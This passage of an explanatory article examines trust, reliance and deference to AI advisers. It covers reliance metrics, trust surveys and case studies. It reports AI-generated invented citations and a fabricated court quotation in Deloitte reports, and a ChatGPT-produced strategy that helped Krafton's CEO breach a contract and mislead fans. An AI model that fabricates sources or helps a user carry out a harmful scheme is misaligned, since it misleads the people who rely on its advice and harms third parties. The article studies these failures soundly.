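# Trust in AI advisers for business, strategy and intelligence analysis, and the risks of deferring to them

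## What does it mean to trust, rely on or defer to an AI adviser?

An AI adviser is an artificial intelligence system whose judgements or recommendations a person or organisation asks for and then acts on. Today the system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Executives, officials and intelligence analysts use such systems, and in most cases a person still makes the final decision. Researchers study how people treat the advice and whether they decide better with it than without it. Their field grew out of older work on pilots and their autopilots and on how people take advice from one another.

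*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes a hypothetical business case in which an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the material into a briefing and an executive approves the recommendation. The executive may learn within a year whether the approval was a mistake. In strategy, a board might ask a system whether to cut a price and how a rival would respond, but it may never find out what the other option would have brought. An intelligence analyst might load two hundred reports of troop movements near a border and ask whether they point to an exercise or an invasion. The analyst is working on a subject that somebody is trying to hide.

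A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a large body of text to predict what comes next, then adjust so that its answers score well with human raters or automatic checks. It answers a question one fragment at a time, computing each fragment from the question and the text so far. A bad recommendation can therefore be as fluent as a good one, and users need a reason other than fluency to rely on a recommendation.

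### Trust, reliance and deference

In everyday speech, "trusting" an AI adviser can mean thinking well of it, acting on its recommendations, or no longer thinking about the question oneself. Researchers use separate terms for these. *Trust* is an attitude, the willingness to depend on an adviser. *Reliance* is behaviour, the extent to which a decision follows the advice. *Deference* is adopting the adviser's judgement in place of one's own, without weighing the reasons afresh.

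*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review covering autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls, is the usual source for the distinction between attitude and behaviour. Lee and See describe trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their model, beliefs about a system shape attitudes towards it, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action as far as circumstances permit. Workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect this process. For example, an operator can trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. "Willingness" is strictly an intention in this model, but the distinction that matters for measurement is between both attitudes and intentions, on the one hand, and actions on the other.

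People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best decision available. The case of Hill's executive suggests that this can also happen when an approval depends on an AI summary that the executive never saw and has no attitude towards. According to *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025), trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance once time constraints, perceived risk or self-confidence affect the decision.

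Recent studies suggest that people's trust in an AI does not reliably predict whether they rely on it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61 per cent of the final trials. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, reports that students complained of the AI's invented facts and shallow reasoning but kept using it, which the study attributes to social factors rather than belief in its competence. *Show me the evidence* (2026), on AI-supported fact-checking, found a moderate positive correlation between trust and following the AI (r = 0.425), with trust scores accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation in agreement. However, it reports a negative correlation within each of its three explanation conditions, so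 the pooled figure is a poor basis for predicting anyone's behaviour from a trust score.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and similarly concluded that high trust does not show whether people follow the right advice and reject the wrong advice. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants or crowd workers, so applying the finding to executives and analysts is an assumption. Records of real conversations cannot easily fill this gap. They show what users say next but little of what users believe or later decide, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out.

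Willingness to depend on an adviser also varies with the adviser's role. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people in the United States and Britain to choose among three AI advisers for hypothetical tasks. Participants turned down all three in 12 per cent of choices when the task was consultation and in 38 per cent when the adviser would act on their behalf. Survey answers about "trusting AI" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what respondents imagined the AI doing.

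Whether a person has deferred to an AI depends on how they reached their judgement, which an observer may be unable to see. Suppose the AI recommends closing a warehouse and the manager, who wanted to keep it, agrees to close it. The manager relied on advice if they went through the argument, compared it with the delivery records and were persuaded, but deferred if they agreed because the system usually does better on such questions. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links deference to the perception that the other party is more capable. It also treats some deference as legitimate, as when people let a calculator do their sums and understand well enough what it can and cannot do.

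*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes AI Preemptionism, one possible view of how to treat a reliable AI system. On this view, a user who recognises a system as a reliable authority in some domain should replace their own reasons with its verdict, not just add the verdict to them. A serious argument for this view is that if the system outperforms the user, also weighing the user's weaker evidence risks reducing accuracy. Whether that follows depends on whether the user can spot the cases in which the system is wrong, which the argument addresses only briefly.

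This kind of deliberate deference differs from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. Someone who defers after studying an adviser's record has weighed evidence about the adviser, though not about the case. Automation bias also differs from the errors it produces. A person with this bias will often be right because the machine is often right, and a careful person can examine all the evidence and still be wrong.

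### Four outcomes and two ratios

*Over-reliance* means following wrong advice when one's own judgement, or a feasible check, would have been right. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice and keeping a wrong judgement. Paper-mill operators in the same review came close to this when they refused to use automated controllers, which undermined the benefits of automation. *Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

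Schemmer and colleagues count these by having participants answer a question alone, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. If the participant's first answer is right and the AI's is wrong, or the reverse, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person keeps own answer | Person switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person was right | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Only the AI was right | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) | Correct AI reliance |

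Cases where the person and the AI give the same answer from the start are excluded from measures of reliance. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that nobody can tell in these cases whether the person relied on the advice or simply held the same opinion. But if both are wrong and a quick check would have shown it, excluding the case leaves a real failure uncounted.

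Each row of the table yields a ratio:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases where only the AI was right in which the person accepted the advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases where only the person was right in which the person rejected the advice.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect decision-maker would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues tested them on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The group that saw the AI's predictions without explanations scored about 0.30 for relative AI reliance and 0.72 for relative self-reliance. They kept most of their right answers but also rejected most of the helpful advice.

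Ten of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review use an older method, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had already made the same mistake unaided, so two published "over-reliance rates" may measure different things. Another difficulty, raised by Schoeffer and colleagues, is that many real decision-makers never record an independent first answer, and those who do may anchor on it. For example, an executive whose briefing already includes the AI's conclusion has no first answer to compare.

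### A hundred decisions

Suppose a manager faces 100 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to extend credit to each of 100 customers, and notes an answer before looking at the AI's. Both are right in 60 cases, only the AI in 20, only the manager in 10, and neither in 10. Because there are only two possible answers, they disagree in exactly the 30 cases where one is right and the other wrong. The number of correct final decisions depends on which answer the manager chooses in those cases.

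| What the manager does | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| Always defers to the AI | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Follows the AI at random in three quarters of disagreements | 0.75 | 0.25 | 77.5 (expected) |
| Accepts 16 of the 20 good corrections, rejects 8 of the 10 bad ones | 0.80 | 0.80 | 84 |

The manager who follows the AI at random keeps the 60 shared successes, gains 15 of the 20 good corrections and preserves 2.5 of the 10 cases where only the manager was right. That makes 77.5 right decisions, compared with 80 from always deferring. In general, following the AI in a random fraction *p* of disagreements gives 70 + 10*p* right decisions on average, so managers who follow it less often do worse. Schoeffer and colleagues prove a parallel result for people who give no first answer and either accept or override each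 recommendation: someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong will never, in expectation, beat an AI that performs better than chance. If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, a person who accepts a random 70 per cent of its recommendations will be right 58 per cent of the time on average.

The manager who scores 84 resists more often than the random one, rejecting the AI's advice in 12 of the 30 disagreements against an average of 7.5. This resistance helps because it falls mostly on the AI's errors. The AI is right in two out of three disagreements, so to beat full deference a manager must reject bad advice at more than twice the rate at which they reject good advice. This manager comfortably meets that condition, rejecting 80 per cent of the bad advice and 20 per cent of the good. The argument for AI Preemptionism is sound only for managers who cannot meet it, and they should defer.

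Counting the random manager's errors can also mislead. On average that manager accepts 7.5 pieces of bad advice and rejects 5 pieces of good advice, so a researcher who counts errors will conclude that the manager relies on the AI too much and should be more sceptical. Yet a manager who can't tell good advice from bad would do better by following the AI every time. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found this kind of contradiction in the literature. To resolve it, their paper *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. It then separates the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases.

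Their accounting can be applied to the manager who scores 84 if we assume, generously, that the files contain enough to settle every disagreement. The best possible score is 90, because in ten cases neither answer was right. This manager follows the AI in 18 disagreements, where the ideal is 20. Someone who also followed it 18 times but chose the cases perfectly would score 88. Of the six correct decisions this manager missed, two come from relying on the AI slightly too little and four from misjudging which advice to take, so telling this manager to "trust the AI less" would address neither problem.

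The more accurate an AI adviser is, the less often a person can override it and still improve on its results. Schoeffer and colleagues consider a setting in which a person either accepts or overrides each recommendation. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the person must accept more than 80 per cent of its recommendations to have any chance of doing better than the AI alone.

### What the example leaves out

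The example gives all 100 decisions equal weight, but real decisions vary in importance. Suppose one of the ten cases where only the manager was right is an acquisition worth as much as twenty ordinary decisions. Ignoring the AI now earns 89 points and deferring to it earns 80, although the AI is still right more often. For this reason, Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs rather than numbers of errors. In intelligence work, the type of error also matters, because missing an invasion seldom does the same amount of harm as raising a false alarm.

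The manager in the example also cannot know the figures 60, 20, 10 and 10. Someone has to estimate them from cases whose outcome has become clear, and the first few cases can easily mislead. If the AI is right in two disagreements out of three, there is still about a 32 per cent chance that it will be right in no more than three of the first six. A board that makes two large acquisitions in a decade cannot wait for more cases as a credit manager can. Lee and See use the word *calibration* for the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities, and *functional specificity* for trust that distinguishes one function of a system from another. Both matter with a language model, because the same program that drafts a sound credit assessment will answer a question about a rival's intentions in the same tone, and a good record on credit assessments is little evidence that it can judge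 a rival's intentions.

Finally, the example has one manager and one AI. If many firms or agencies ask the same model similar questions, they may all make the same mistake at once, and comparing any single manager with the AI would not reveal that risk.

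## How much do the public and business leaders say they trust AI advice?

Most American adults have used an AI system, but very few would let one make an important decision about a person without supervision. Business leaders report more confidence. In several surveys, most of them say they trust AI to help with decisions, and about a third of executives who use AI at work say they trust it more than their own judgement. These figures are hard to compare because pollsters have mostly asked the public about AI making decisions and leaders about AI helping with them. Companies that sell AI or data products paid for most of the surveys of leaders.

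### The public

*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a Rutgers University survey of 5,154 US adults conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026, found that 27 per cent use AI every day. Yet fewer than one in ten would let it decide unsupervised who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier access to a medical procedure, and between 45 and 54 per cent said AI should have no part in those decisions. More people would let AI assist, with 34 per cent accepting its help in hiring if it did not make the final decision and 26 per cent accepting its help with parole.

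For the Rutgers survey, a market research firm filled quotas from people who take surveys online, and the researchers reweighted the answers to match the population. Because the sample was not random, it may contain too many keen AI users. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults from a probability-based panel in June and July, found that only 16 per cent had used AI almost every day in the past month. But an excess of keen users would probably make the Rutgers respondents more willing to let AI decide, so the sampling is unlikely to explain their reluctance.

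The Annenberg figures support that inference. The pollsters asked what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. Among heavy users, 29 per cent expected a positive impact and 29 per cent a negative one, compared with 9 per cent and 54 per cent among non-users. This does not show that using AI makes people like it, since people who like it have more reason to use it. The question was also about the country's future, not the quality of AI advice, so the answers are weak evidence about trust in an AI adviser.

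The best-known trust question has the same problem. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, reports that 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30 to 20 per cent over the same period. But someone could think a chatbot gives excellent advice and still distrust the companies that use AI on their customers.

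Gallup's questions about whether AI does particular tasks better or worse than people come closer to measuring trust in its advice. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who think AI gives worse advice than people fell by six percentage points for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of that shift was towards "about as well as people", and respondents still rate AI below people on both. Views of its hiring recommendations barely changed. The share who say AI does more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2026, with a dip in between. Americans seem somewhat more impressed by AI's competence than they were in 2023, but no less worried about its effects.

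In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, 55 per cent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to HCAMag's *Workers Are Using A.I. They Don't Trust*. That is higher than Gallup's figure, and the wording probably accounts for much of the difference. Gallup asked about AI's effect on society and let respondents answer that it does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52 per cent did.

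Quinnipiac also found that 76 per cent trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever. "Some of the time" is a sensible answer for anyone who checks what an AI tells them and finds that it is sometimes wrong. Analysts usually count the whole 76 per cent as distrustful, which makes these careful users look like sceptics.

A question about medical scans is more informative because respondents had to assume that the AI was more accurate than a human. Even so, 81 per cent wanted both a human and an AI to read their scans, and 3 per cent wanted the AI alone. Choosing both is reasonable for someone who thinks a doctor would catch some of the AI's mistakes, but the answers suggest that better accuracy scores alone will not persuade many people to defer to AI.

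People may also be poor judges of how well they understand AI. The Rutgers researchers asked respondents whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users averaged 49 per cent correct and the whole sample 48 per cent, about what they would get by guessing if everyone answered every item. Yet 82 per cent of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59 per cent of all respondents. Frequent users' greater confidence is weak evidence that they know when to rely on AI.

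Nearly all these figures come from the United States, where distrust may be unusually high. Salesforce's *U.S. Workers Are More Wary of AI Than Their Global Peers* describes a survey of more than 1,500 desk workers on four continents who classed themselves as AI sceptics or advocates. American workers were 43 per cent more likely than the average worker worldwide to be sceptical. Salesforce sells AI software and surveyed only desk workers, so the result is weak evidence about the public in other countries.

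### Executives, managers and other workers

The best evidence that leaders trust AI more than other people do comes from Charter, a workplace research and media company, because it put the same question to people at different ranks. In August 2026 it surveyed 5,002 US office workers at companies with at least 100 employees, all of whom used AI at work. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, gives the shares who said they trusted AI more than their own judgement:

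| Rank | Respondents | Trust AI over own judgement (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Executives, including vice presidents, owners and founders | 503 | 32.8 |
| Managers | 1,547 | 34.8 |
| Individual contributors | 2,952 | 16.3 |

If we treat these groups as random samples, the gap between executives and individual contributors is 16.5 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The 2-point difference between executives and managers is well within the margin of error. The main difference is therefore between people who manage others and people who do not, although headlines about the survey singled out executives. About two-thirds of executives did not say they trusted AI over themselves.

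The question also doesn't specify which judgements it covers. An executive who trusts AI over their own memory of last quarter's sales, but not over their view of a merger, could give the same answer as one who trusts it over both.

*Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that 81 per cent of executives said they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it, compared with 71 per cent of workers. But executives were also 3.3 times as likely as workers to report using output they doubted, which fits the point that people can rely on advice they do not trust. This makes the fact-checking figure less reassuring, since checking protects a decision only if the executive discards output that fails the check.

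Other surveys of workers suggest more caution, though they ask different questions. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a poll of more than 1,000 US workers by Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder. In it, 97 per cent said they turned to their own judgement or to coworkers or managers before AI. That is compatible with Charter's 16.3 per cent, because a worker can start from their own view and still defer to the AI when its answer differs. Batchelder also cites a Gallup study of 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29, in which 69 per cent of those with jobs trusted work done without AI more than AI-assisted work. Workers may be less cautious in practice than they say, since workers surveyed by Epoch AI said they used 66 per cent of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits.

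### SAP's 74 per cent

Executives' trust in AI became a news story in March 2025, when the business-software company SAP announced that 74 per cent of them had more confidence in AI for advice than in certain people. Journalists still repeat the figure, including Batchelder in November 2026, but they disagree about who those people were. SAP's own publications disagree too:

- The press release, SAP's *New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves* (2025), compares AI with "family and friends".
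- The infographic, SAP's *AI has a seat in the C-Suite* (2025), compares it with "colleagues and friends" and specifies business advice.
- SAP's chief AI officer for the Americas, Coyle, in *AI's rise to the C-suite*, wrote of friends or colleagues.
- A blog post by SAP went back to friends or family.

Without the original questionnaire, it is impossible to tell which version is correct, so the 74 per cent figure is not good evidence for either. Preferring AI to relatives for business advice would be unremarkable, since most executives' relatives know little about the company, but preferring it to colleagues would mean discounting people who know the business and may have spent weeks on the problem.

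The title of the press release rests on the 44 per cent of executives who would override a decision they had already planned to make, based on AI insights. But changing a plan in the light of new information is an ordinary use of advice and need not involve trusting AI over oneself. In the press, Lazarus (2025) made a stronger claim in *CEOs are turning to AI for business advice*, writing that 44 per cent "defer to the technology's reasoning over their own insights". This wording presents what executives would do as something they already do, and treats reconsidering a decision as deferring to AI.

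SAP also overstates the survey's precision. The polling firm Wakefield Research questioned 300 executives at US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. The infographic gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, which would require a random sample of about 1,000. A random sample of 300 has a margin of up to 5.7 points. Even that understates the uncertainty, because these executives weren't randomly selected but chose to answer an email invitation.

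The figures for subgroups are even less precise. *Trust AI or Peers More for Advice?* (Shein, 2025) reports that 85 per cent of board members favoured AI advice, compared with 58 per cent of other executives. If those two groups together produced the overall figure of 74 per cent, only about 120 respondents were other executives.

SAP had an interest in the result, as the same press release recommends an SAP product as a way to give AI reliable business data. A sponsor has a reason to choose questions likely to produce favourable answers and to publicise the most striking ones, though sponsorship does not make a survey false.

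### How wording changes leaders' answers

ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reports a survey of British business leaders by Confluent, a company that sells data-streaming software. In the survey, 62 per cent said they used AI to make most of their decisions, and 70 per cent said they second-guessed their own judgement when it conflicted with the AI's recommendation. The survey also found that 91 per cent would feel more confident using AI if it ran on real-time data, which Confluent's products supply.

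A much larger survey that no AI vendor sponsored makes the 62 per cent look doubtful. Futurism's *A Huge Survey of CEOs and Other Execs Just Found Something Damning* describes an analysis from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Two-thirds used AI personally, and average use was 1.5 hours a week. Even if that average includes the third who never use it, users would spend only about two and a quarter hours a week. Both findings might be accurate, since an executive could ask quick questions about many decisions in that time, but then "using AI to make a decision" may often mean little more than a brief query.

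Surveys that specify what the AI would do produce very different levels of trust:

- Lichtenberg (2025) reports on a survey of 603 business and technology leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, with sponsorship from Amazon Web Services and the automation company Workato. It asked about AI agents, systems that can take actions as well as give advice.
- BriefGlance's *US Corporate Leaders Signal AI Adoption Lag Despite Growth Optimism* summarises a survey by the consultancy EY-Parthenon that named particular business decisions.
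- Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) covers a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries for the software company SAS.
- Associations Now's *A Path for CEOs on AI* covers IBM's 2026 survey of more than 2,000 chief executives.

The table puts their results alongside those of Charter, SAP and Confluent.

| What leaders said | Per cent | Survey | Reported by |
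|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trust AI agents to run core processes autonomously | 6 | Harvard Business Review Analytic Services | Lichtenberg |
| Trust AI over their own judgement | 32.8 | Charter | Peck |
| Trust AI output for pricing, product development or acquisitions | 34 or less | EY-Parthenon | BriefGlance |
| Would trust AI to make business decisions on their behalf | 38 | SAP | SAP |
| Rely more on AI than on colleagues' advice | 46 | Confluent | ITPro |
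| Trust agentic AI | 66 | SAS | Semafor |
| Comfortable using AI to help inform major strategic decisions | about 67 | IBM | Associations Now |
| Trust AI to help them make complex decisions | 79 | Confluent | ITPro |

The surveys differ in country, date and sample, so small differences between rows mean little, but a range from 6 to 79 per cent is too wide to ignore. The figures tend to be higher when the AI only helps than when it would replace the leader's judgement or act alone. Naming a specific decision also seems to lower them. Two-thirds of IBM's chief executives were comfortable with AI helping to inform "major strategic decisions", but when EY-Parthenon asked about pricing, product development and acquisitions, no more than 34 per cent trusted the output.

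IBM's *Only 25% of workers are using AI* (2026) reports that chief executives in its survey expect AI to make 48 per cent of operational decisions without human intervention by 2030, up from 25 per cent today. Associations Now changed the meaning of the 48 per cent figure, reporting it as the share of chief executives who believe AI can handle some decisions alone by then. Both of IBM's figures are executives' estimates rather than counts of actual decisions.

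In the SAS survey, the most common reason respondents gave for overriding AI was that its answer lacked a good enough explanation. They gave this reason more than twice as often as the answer being wrong. This suggests that many leaders judge advice partly by its explanation, which is risky because a language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

Leaders may also have reasons to sound more confident than they are. *C-Suite Leaders Admit Overstating Confidence in Their AI Strategy, New Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of 300 executives at large US companies had projected more confidence in their company's AI strategy than they felt. Wakefield Research, SAP's pollster, ran the survey for KUNGFU.AI, an AI consultancy that benefits from the finding because it advises uncertain executives. Confidence in a strategy is also different from trust in advice. But if executives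 exaggerate their confidence to boards and investors, they may do the same with pollsters.

These polls record what leaders are willing to say about AI. None of them tracks actual decisions, so they cannot show whether leaders rely on AI too much. A leader who claims to trust AI over their own judgement may still regularly overrule it. Peck makes a narrower version of this point about Charter's survey, noting that it does not show whether executives follow AI advice when a decision matters.

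### Why leaders report more trust than the public

Much of the apparent gap comes from comparing questions about assistance with questions about control. In the Rutgers survey, people were several times as willing to let AI assist with hiring as to let it decide. Park and colleagues' experiment on choosing an AI adviser found the same preference, and the table shows that leaders share it. Six per cent of leaders fully trust AI to run something important by itself, which is close to the share of the public, fewer than one in ten, who would let it make a final decision. The comparison is rough, because "fully trust" is a strong phrase and the leaders answered a year earlier.

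However, Charter asked executives and individual contributors the same question, and everyone in the sample used AI at work, so neither different questions nor the difference between users and non-users can explain its results. Executives might use AI more often, and heavy users in the Annenberg survey were more positive. Testing this would require comparing people of different ranks who use AI equally often, and the published figures do not include that comparison.

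People may also judge AI differently when it is used to make decisions about them. An executive who asks a chatbot about a job applicant can ignore the answer, while the applicant has no say in whether it is followed. Some of the data fits this explanation. Among British leaders in the Confluent survey, 27 per cent said they used AI for hiring and firing. In the Quinnipiac poll, 80 per cent of Americans said they would be unwilling to work for an AI supervisor that assigned their tasks and set their schedule, although 51 per cent used AI to research topics. But the surveys asked different people about different tasks, so the explanation is plausible but untested. A proper test would ask the same people about one hiring system, first as the manager using it and then as the applicant.

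There is some evidence that leaders are under pressure to decide quickly. In the Confluent survey, 92 per cent said senior decisions had become faster over the past three years, and 62 per cent said they lacked time to analyse data before a decision was due. *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* (Associations Now, 2026), which covers the same survey, reports that 65 per cent felt decision-making had become less collaborative as a result of using AI. These figures show that leaders feel rushed and use AI, but they do not show that the most rushed leaders trust it most, as the time-pressure explanation requires.

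Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, attributes executives' greater trust in AI to pressure to have answers quickly. He also argues that AI is better at the summaries leaders need than at the specific problems workers face. Both explanations are his opinions, not survey results. If AI is more accurate on the questions executives ask, some of their extra trust is justified. Charter did not measure accuracy, so its survey cannot show whether the trust is well founded.

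Elliott also suggests that executives use output they doubt because they have less fear of losing their jobs over a mistake. But in a survey by the AI software company Dataiku, reported by Associations Now, 80 per cent of chief executives felt their jobs were at risk if they could not deliver clear wins from AI this year. Both claims could be true if boards punish executives more readily for adopting AI slowly than for following bad AI advice. Executives in that position would have reason to use AI and speak well of it, even if they privately doubted its answers.

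## What have organisations handed to AI advisers, and who answered for the errors?

A survey of workers, some official letters and two court judgments show part of what organisations have let AI do, which polls about trust don't cover. Workers have mostly handed AI the tasks that come before a decision, such as analysing data and reading documents, and a person still signs the result. In the best-documented failures, the organisation that used the AI had to answer for the AI's output.

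### What workers delegate

The best evidence on everyday work is Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), because it uses a probability-based panel. In July 2026, Ipsos asked 1,106 employed American adults about ten common tasks. One in five said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The poll's margin of error is 3 percentage points (Ipsos, 2026).

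Respondents had most often moved data analysis to AI in this way (7.1 per cent), then reading work documents (5.7 per cent) and maintaining records (5.3 per cent). The 20 per cent includes anyone who has moved at least one task, however small, and the survey had no question about who makes decisions. AI also tends to do only part of a task. Ten per cent of workers who design software had handed over all or nearly all of that work, and the share was below 7 per cent for every other task.

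Workers used 66 per cent of AI outputs with little or no editing, including only 6 per cent that they left completely unchanged. Light editing is hard to interpret because a worker who checks every figure and finds them all correct will change very little, and so will one who checks nothing. Epoch AI warns that the amount of editing does not directly measure quality. To learn what happens when nobody checks, we need cases in which the AI's mistakes were later discovered.

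### Two consultancy reports with invented sources

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review independently whether the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare was working as intended. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

With the department's agreement, Deloitte used a language model to help analyse the system's code. It also used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, but did not tell the department. Its report cited research that did not exist and, according to Paoli (2025), contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

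Neither Deloitte nor the department caught these errors before publication. An academic who studies welfare told a journalist about them, and the journalist wrote to the department on 22 August 2025, seven weeks after the date on the report. Letters released by the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) include the journalist's list. Two of the books on it were attributed to a legal scholar, Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed.

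Another citation error was harder to spot. Deloitte had cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title and used it to support principles of software design. According to the journalist, the article argues against "excessive restricted conditionality" in welfare. Someone who checked that the journal had published an article by Carney on those pages, but didn't read it, might have let the citation through.

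Deloitte's staff apologised and attributed the errors to poorly transcribed citations. On 2 September, Deloitte told the finance department that AI had probably contributed to them. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that nobody had told her department this. She demanded the return of the final payment of A$97,587.11, saying that the report fell below professional standards and that Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte repaid the money, about 22 per cent of the contract's value. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

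Deloitte corrected the citations and the case summary but kept all its findings and recommendations. This is defensible if the findings rested on the code analysis and the citations were only background. However, that analysis is harder for readers to check than a citation, because they would need access to the code. There is no mention in the released letters of a fault in the analysis or of an outside check of it. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed the review that followed the complaint.

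Deloitte's Canadian firm made similar errors in a plan that Newfoundland and Labrador paid nearly C$1.6 million for to relieve its shortage of health workers. The plan projected staffing in 21 occupations over ten years and made more than 100 recommendations, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025).

Newfoundland and Labrador published the healthcare plan in May 2025. In November, a reporter asked researchers about papers the plan credited to them. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* lists at least four citations to papers that do not exist or appear not to. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, said her team never carried out the cost-effectiveness study listed under its name and never had the financial data to do so.

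These errors bore more directly on the advice than most of those in Australia. Deloitte had cited MacLeod's supposed study to argue that paying staff to stay costs less than recruiting and training replacements. It cited another non-existent paper for the claim that local recruitment is usually the most cost-effective option. Both claims, which may be true, affect how a province spends its health budget.

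The province asked Deloitte to check its own work, according to Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations*. Deloitte accepted that the citations were wrong but stood by the plan. It called itself "fully responsible for the quality of our work" in The Independent (Newfoundland and Labrador)'s *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. So in both countries, the firm that made the errors also judged whether they affected its advice. Deloitte's report was the second major report in the province found to contain false citations, CTV News reported, and the government then promised a review of how AI is used.

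### A chief executive's takeover plan

Strategic advice can be bad even when it contains no invented facts. A dispute over a video game studio left an unusually detailed record of one example. In 2021 the South Korean publisher Krafton bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million plus an earnout, a further payment of up to $250 million that depended on later revenue. The contract left three executives in control of the studio and allowed Krafton to dismiss them only for serious misconduct, such as fraud or intentional dishonesty.

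In May 2025, Krafton's finance team forecast that the studio's next game would trigger an earnout of about $192 million. Krafton valued the whole studio at about $93.5 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, felt he had overpaid and feared looking like a "pushover". On 2 June a colleague named Park warned him that if Krafton dismissed the studio's executives, it would probably still owe the earnout and could be sued.

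Kim then asked ChatGPT, which answered, much as his human adviser had, that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. He complained to Park about the contract and kept consulting ChatGPT. At its suggestion, he set up a task force to either negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio.

When Kim asked what to do if negotiations failed, ChatGPT produced a strategy. It advised Krafton to:

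- present the dispute to the public as a matter of quality and fans' trust;
- lock down the rights to publish the game on Steam, an online games store;
- prepare material for a legal defence;
- offer key staff incentives to stay;
- combine legal and financial pressure with offers of support.

Kim shared the strategy with Krafton's head of strategy and operations, and the legal department wrote a letter of demands to the founders. Over the next month Krafton followed most of the recommendations. It falsely told fans that the studio's founders were considering an invitation to lead the game again. It kept control of the Steam page so that the studio could not release the game, and on 1 July it dismissed the three executives.

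The studio's former shareholders sued. In March 2026 the judge ruled in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026) that Krafton had breached the contract, and reinstated the studio's chief executive. The ruling also extended the earnout period by 258 days to make up for his absence, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Time Back on the Clock* (2026). The court left any damages to a later phase of the case.

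Kim knew what he wanted before he asked ChatGPT. He resisted its first answer, which was sound, and acted on later ones that helped him pursue his goal, so his case is a poor example of an executive deferring to a machine. Telling him to be more sceptical of AI might only have made it easier for him to dismiss the first answer.

Krafton also had people involved at every stage, including lawyers, but they did not prevent the outcome. A fact-checker would have been little help either, because the strategy summary that Will quotes consists of tactics rather than factual claims. The strategy's main fault was that it helped Krafton take control of a studio that the contract had left to others.

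### A yes-or-no question about grants

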